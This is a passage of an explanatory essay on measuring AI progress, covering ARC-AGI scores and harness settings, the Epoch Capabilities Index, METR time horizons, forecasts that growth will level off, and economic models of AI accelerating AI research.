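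ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of these tasks, but the average person does not score 100%. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two to ten untrained people tried each task and at least two solved it. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

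### Why scores fall and then recover

With each new version, the leading systems' scores have fallen almost to the bottom of the scale, which suggests that much of their skill at the old puzzles did not carry over. There is also direct evidence of specialised training. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, the prompt contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, so it must have seen ARC material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models are overfitted to both older versions in some such way, intentionally or not.

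An experiment with the new games showed a clearer failure of transfer. After seeing only three of the public games, researchers wrote programs to help models play. One program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The human designers had supplied strategies that happened to help in some games but not in others.

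But part of each fall comes from how the tasks are chosen. ARC Prize wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it looks for tasks that people can do and current systems cannot. A test built that way will start near zero for as long as any such tasks exist. The low opening scores show that such tasks existed in March 2026, but not how common they are among all the things people do. Someone could just as easily build a test on which people would score near zero, for example by choosing long multiplication problems.

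The recoveries count against the sceptics. ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet reports that Chollet once called language models a dead end on the way to human-like AI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. A defender could reply that he was criticising different systems from today's. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the progress to models that reason before they answer, and reports that models without this step still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. This supports his criticism of the earlier models but not the delay he expected, because developers could add the missing step to language models without starting again with something else.

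ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that AI systems would need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned.

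Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the 55 games ARC Prize used for scoring are not public and the designers gave them different mechanics from the public ones. Practice on many invented games could still have helped, but outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data to check.

Astra's best run cost about 340 dollars a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly 13 dollars for each game they attempted and 5 more for each they finished. The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. Unlike most work, the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win. If AI learns best where a program can check its answers, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, success in these games is weaker evidence of how well AI would do at tasks with no clear measure of success.

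### One model with two scores

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the current screen, passes on its move and controls what information carries over to the next turn. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained most of the difference about five weeks before Astra's launch. It examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Sol was like a chess player who keeps a list of recent moves with brief notes but forgets the plan after each one. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction",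 in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Retained reasoning may not fully explain Astra's higher score. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. Either that setting leaves some hidden reasoning on, or most of the gain in this case came from a better record of the game.

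ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment, and it thinks a truly general system should cope with those conditions. The higher score seems more relevant to what AI can now do, since people are not made to forget their plans between moves. The memory functions behind the higher score are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products. They contain no advice about the games, unlike the program that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

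Mixing the two set-ups distorts the trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a very large improvement between successive models, but a forecaster who compared 7.8% with 99.9% would be counting a change of software settings as a gain in intelligence.

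### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Any single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Its scores therefore can't be used to rank models within either group. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks.

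The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark $b$. The predicted score is a logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models do not all need to take the same tests, because benchmarks that share some models make it possible to compare the others, much as overlapping tests let Flynn compare generations. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and known errors in the questions do not lower the maximum score.

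GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the pace before April 2024.

A steady rise in the index can produce sudden jumps on individual tests. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.1 and the best model starts at 10%. If capability rises by 14 points a year, the score rises to 31% after one year, 65% after two, 88% after three and 97% after four. On a steeper curve, the climb from low scores to high ones could take little more than a year, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. A leap on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that AI progress in general has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect a real acceleration, including one caused by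 AI doing AI research.

However, the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. If it had chosen 100 and 200, the same progress would be 70 points a year instead of 14. The formula would be the same except that each steepness would be a fifth as large.

The spacing of the points is also a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Under the logistic formula, equal steps in the index multiply the odds of success by the same factor, as in chess Elo ratings. A straight line on the index is therefore exponential growth in the odds, and neither description is more correct than the other. Epoch AI's finding of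 a faster pace since 2024 holds on the index's scale, but another scale that ranked the models identically could show a larger acceleration or none.

### A common factor in models and in people

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A single scale wouldn't make sense otherwise. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation in a set of mental tests.

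The higher figure does not mean that models have more general intelligence than people. The 156 models range from small ones to the largest available, and those with more computing power and better training data do better at nearly everything. If psychologists gave a set of tests to children aged five to eighteen without allowing for age, they would also find a very strong common factor, much of it due to age. Developers also work to raise their scores on the same popular benchmarks, which would make those scores rise together even if the underlying skills were separate.

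A better test of generality is whether the factor predicts performance on tasks outside the set. Some evidence suggests that it does. For the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, the average score on the three human tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (0.09). They correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had scores on both. Visual puzzles may therefore depend on an ability that the common factor mostly doesn't capture, at least in models of that generation.

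Even if benchmark scores share a strong common factor, that factor may not be what is rising over time. In the Flynn effect, scores on IQ subtests that correlate within a generation rose at very different rates across generations. The index could likewise rise because developers improve the particular skills its 41 benchmarks test. Epoch AI has said it plans to let users who disagree with its selection choose their own subset. That would show how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not how well models do work that no benchmark covers.

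The research organisation METR measures its time horizon in human working time, which is a more familiar unit. Another approach is to look at what people produce with AI instead of using tests.

### More code and slightly more software

Programming is the fairest test of AI's practical results, because AI systems are good at it and developers adopted them early. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) summarises a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

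One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same. The output of releases then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 if $s$ is about 36%. On that assumption, we should expect the gap between the two figures if people still spend most of their time deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. The weak response in downloads also suggests that people have only so much use for new programs, however cheap they become. Some of the extra activity may have produced code of little value.

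This matters for the argument from growth because it suggests that a large gain on one kind of task can produce a much smaller gain in useful results. It is weaker evidence that the AI lacked general ability, because even a system with enough such ability could have also taken over the reviewing and planning only if firms had allowed it to.

Defenders of the argument reply that organisations adapt slowly. They usually cite electric motors. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not get large productivity gains until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them so each machine had its own motor instead of sharing one central shaft. Software firms may similarly have to reorganise reviewing and testing before faster coding makes them more productive.

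The reply is plausible. If it is right, releases and their use will catch up with coding activity over the next few years even if the models stop improving. A persistent gap would favour the sceptics. The study appeared the day before OpenAI began to release Astra, so it cannot show whether the newest models have narrowed the gap.

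## The length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasts that it will level off

The research non-profit METR measures AI capability with a time horizon, expressed in hours of skilled human work. The measure has a true zero, unlike an IQ score, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be twice as long as another's. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of the results is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and several writers have forecast that the growth it shows will soon stop.

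### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take people up to 30 hours. AI systems attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

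AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this with a logistic curve. If a task takes people a time $t$, a model's chance $p$ of completing it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is $h$, since the model has even odds of completing a task of that length, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, which is roughly right for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes.

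By the same formula, if $\beta$ stays at 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.5, which turns a 50% chance into a 60% chance. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore raises the odds steadily on a logarithmic scale, like the one used for Elo ratings in chess.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. Doing many small jobs does not lengthen a model's horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

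A task's length explains only part of how hard it is for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
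| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The margins of error are wide, from just under 3 hours to just over 12 for Opus 4.5.

The last figure includes a correction. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made the strongest models' horizons too long. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon, first reported as about 14.5 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The other figures in the table predate the correction, so those for the later models are probably somewhat too high.

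How fast the horizon has grown depends on the starting year and on the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated doubling times with both:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days is 3.6-fold growth a year, and a doubling every 89 days is 17-fold. The columns differ partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed.

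Each later starting point gives a shorter doubling time, as it would if growth were hyperbolic. A single speed-up around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, would produce the same pattern. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but its comparison covered only models released by March 2025.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, says the faster pace made its author's forecasts look much too conservative within a month. The forecasts dated from when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The pace since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

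### Where the test ran out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called those tasks "nearly saturated". To measure a model's 50% horizon accurately, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including some that the model usually fails. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours.

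The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. It calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

With so few informative tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR analyses them. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

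A handful of tasks can have as large an effect. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed its high scores on five research-engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 results, which depended on only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Since the topics were public, a developer could train for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other tests. That is a good defence of the overall trend, but it doesn't make the latest data points more precise.

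The 16-hour limit comes from the test. If AI progress had levelled off, new models would have kept failing the same long tasks, but there were few tasks left that these models could not complete. A saturated test cannot show that progress continued either, so METR needed harder tasks.

METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is slightly slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January, but METR has since changed both its tasks and its fitting procedure, so the difference is poor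 evidence of a slowdown.

### Why the data cannot locate a ceiling

If the horizon follows a logistic curve, its early values will be as poor a guide to the ceiling as the early figures for American oil production were. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles about every four months. The table shows how it grows with a ceiling of 50 hours, a ceiling of 500 hours and no ceiling.

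| Month | Ceiling of 50 hours | Ceiling of 500 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 24 | 28 | 57 | 64 |
| 36 | 46 | 253 | 512 |

After a year, the three curves give horizons within about an hour of one another. METR's margins of error often span a factor of two in each direction, so METR couldn't tell the curves apart at that point. The curve with the 50-hour ceiling falls to half the value of the exponential curve only in month 23, when it has reached about half its ceiling. By month 36, the highest horizon is 11 times the lowest.

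The same weakness makes any fitted ceiling unstable. If the model released in month 12 scores 8.0 hours, the best-fitting curve has no ceiling. If it scores 7.0 hours because of a couple of unlucky failures, the best-fitting ceiling is 50 hours. METR cites this instability as a reason not to fit a logistic curve to its trend, since small differences in the data would yield "wildly different asymptotes". METR also sees no sign of slowing, but in this example no clear sign would appear until the ceiling was close.

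### The Wharton forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its midpoint, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth was already slowing.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The leading models released just before and after the midpoint, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in the data available at the time, so the implied ceiling was about 200 minutes.

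They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is a product of two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the basic language model and $r$ is the ability added by training it to reason. Both $b$ and $r$ follow logistic curves, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their weights. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing until the last of them levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of technologies, except that Ge and colleagues did not assume another technology would arrive. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened.

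Newer models have scored above the three-hour ceiling. Seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR published a score of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. The margin of error extended down to 110 minutes, so that score alone could not refute the forecast. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

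The two-part forecast is harder to judge because it left several more months for growth. But if the horizon had risen from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at METR's old pace, it would have reached only about six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached about twice that in February, and Astra's horizon of a working week is several times longer than Opus 4.6's.

One weakness is how Ge and colleagues fitted the simple curve. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% therefore counts as an error of 17 minutes, while predicting double GPT-4's five-minute horizon counts as an error of only five. As a result, the curve mostly describes the last few models, and its ceiling is especially sensitive to them. Its average squared error was about 12 times smaller than that of METR's exponential, but METR had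 not chosen its curve to minimise that error. The S-curve also has an advantage over an exponential because its ceiling can be adjusted, as in Modis's fit to American output.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their own ceiling failed within weeks, which supports their point about fragility but made the ceiling a poor guide to when growth would stop.

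### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton forecast first among mistaken predictions that a trend was about to level off. The solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* rank second. Year after year, they showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the fall slowing sooner than it did, rank third.

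Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He thinks nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engine. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967.

He picked the three failed forecasts to make a point, so they do not show how often forecasts of levelling off are wrong. An equally good list of trends that people extended too far would include the population curve of 1960 and Kurzweil's projected clock speeds.

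His rule for a trend that nobody understands does not depend on the list. Suppose someone looks at a trend at a random moment in its life, when it has already lasted $s$ years. The chance that it ends within another $r$ years is

$$P = 1-\frac{s}{s+r} = \frac{r}{s+r}$$

A trend that has lasted seven years will end within two more only if the observer arrived in the last two-ninths of its life. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point, the chance of that is 2/9, or about 22%. Alexander dates the trend from 2019 and also gets 22%.

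He also writes that we should expect another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The distribution has no finite mean because extremely long durations are too likely. One such trend in ten would last more than another 63 years, and one in a hundred more than another 693.

The estimate depends heavily on starting the count in 2019. With a start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance of the trend ending within two years falls to 12.5%. With a start in 2024, it rises to 50%. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours 2024, since the pace appears to have changed in about that year, based on METR's figures. Even then, the chance of levelling off is below 50%, because the next change could be a further acceleration.

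The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last once it has become spectacular. If trends attract the most attention shortly before they peak, as Chislenko suggested, the rule overestimates how much longer they will last.

### Known limits on AI progress

Alexander recommends the rule only to people who know nothing else, and we know some things about AI. For example, developers cannot keep tripling their spending on chips, electricity and data centres every year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of a more specific limit on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in reasoning. This training at first used a small share of developers' computing power.

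Suppose reinforcement learning's share of computing rises from 1% to 50% in two years while total computing grows fourfold a year. Computing for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth has to fall back towards fourfold a year. This argument is better than fitting a ceiling to the horizons because it rests on a cause that outsiders could check if developers published their spending. But it predicts a return to slower exponential growth, not a plateau. The 3.6-month doubling time from November suggests no large slowdown had happened by then.

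*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that computing, algorithms and data will all run short, that new knowledge requires slow experiments, and that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. It reasons that a single limit is enough to stop exponential growth. In its view, the likely upper limit for AI is the equivalent of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

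One commenter also expected AI to follow an S-curve, but to level off far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and a brain has to fit through the birth canal, so the human level is unlikely to be the highest possible. People also learn from much less data than language models do, so better learning methods exist. The author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest and relied more on the need for experiments. That need is a much more serious obstacle in drug research, where a trial takes years, than in programming, where a test may take seconds.

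### What a longer horizon measures

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Differences of this size may mean only that some fields lag behind others. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, the slower field would be a little over two years behind. This estimate holds only if horizons in both fields are growing at the same pace, and for some work, length is not a useful measure. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict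 whether a model could do it.

Work without a checkable answer is the clearest exception. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found the same divide inside AI companies, where agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement.

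The tasks AI can complete are much shorter in day-to-day AI research than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark were 41 times as long as the Google estimate and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

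Part of this gap exists because METR times outsiders who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, exponential growth will have held more for tidy tasks than for the messier work of research.

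Even on tidy tasks, multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise steeply, among longer tasks. A future leap or stall in the horizon might then reflect the tasks more than the models.

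A longer horizon can also come from making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, even if the first is capable of every individual step. Real tasks are less simple, because models can notice and repair errors. The example also implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas for Opus 4.6 it is closer to a tenth.

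The time-horizon scale cannot measure ability far beyond the human range, because it defines a task's length as the time people take to complete it. A proof that nobody could find has no such length. A system that did at least as well as METR's professionals on tasks of every length might have no finite horizon, even if it were only slightly more able than they are. A horizon that rose rapidly towards infinity would therefore not by itself be an intelligence explosion.

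An AI system that could only complete projects that take people up to a year would still matter a great deal. If it worked reliably and several times faster than people, thousands of copies could change the economy without being more intelligent than a good engineer. They could also speed up AI research, if enough of that research consists of tasks with checkable results.

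## AI that speeds up AI research

Many people expect a rapid jump in intelligence because they think AI will take over AI research and push progress well above its old pace. Their argument does not depend on past trends continuing. If they are right, decades of steady growth show only how fast people could do the research. A shortage of chips or electricity would not necessarily stop the speedup, because AI could keep finding better methods for the chips developers already own.

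I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the process also has to repeat, with each AI designing a better successor, a step Good left implicit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

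Chalmers covered this gap by assuming that more intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations the latest AI is 117 times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain is only half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no AI in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

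Diminishing returns are therefore the main reason to doubt the premise, and Thorstad thinks the measured returns to computing already fall short of what it requires. Hanson and Brown argued over the same point in 1998, when neither had figures for how fast the problems get harder, but economists now have rough estimates. Most of their models track how efficiently AI uses computing, which avoids having to define "10% more intelligent".

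### A model of the loop

The usual model has one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, $E$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. In most recent versions, $A$ stands for algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when researchers get the same performance from half the computation.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.

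The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. At $\varphi = 1$, a team of fixed size improves $A$ by the same percentage every year. Below 1, that percentage falls each year. Bloom and colleagues found this decline in research productivity in most of the areas they studied.

While people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose that AI can do all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many copies, so $E$ rises in step with $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $E$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

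$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\varphi-1}$$

This is the feedback equation that Sandberg reviews, with exponent $\lambda+\varphi$, so growth accelerates only if the sum is greater than 1. If the sum is less than 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research and the number of AI copies keeps growing.

Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-\lambda-\varphi}$ times as long as the one before. If $\lambda+\varphi$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings, including the first, take about 7.7 times as long as the first alone. If $\lambda+\varphi$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

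| Improvement in $A$ | Years if $\lambda+\varphi=1.2$ | Years if $\lambda+\varphi=1$ | Years if $\lambda+\varphi=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| A million-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| A billion-fold | 7.6 | 30 | 424 |

The three cases differ by less than a factor of two in how long they take to reach a 32-fold improvement, so it would be hard to tell early on which one we were in. The transition could also be fast even if the sum is below 1. If the first doubling took three months instead of a year, even the slowest case would reach a thousandfold improvement in about five years.

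Researchers estimate the strength of the loop from the ratio $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If $\varphi$ is below 1, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when $\lambda+\varphi$ is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of 0.83 for chess software, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

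Even a loop that passes the threshold differs somewhat from what Good described, because in the standard model the number of copies of an AI keeps growing but none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Tadepalli objects that the model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But developers could also have their AI researchers work on making AI more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

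### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AIs that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might be unable to test their ideas. Or they might choose and design experiments so carefully that they learned far more from each one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, which Nordhaus used for the whole economy. Here it measures how easily researchers can make up for a lack of computing. They derived a different condition for an explosion in each case:

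| Researchers can replace computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily ($\sigma > 1$) | $\lambda+\varphi > 1$ |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | $(1-\gamma)\lambda+\varphi > 1$ |
| Poorly ($\sigma < 1$) | $\varphi > 1$ |

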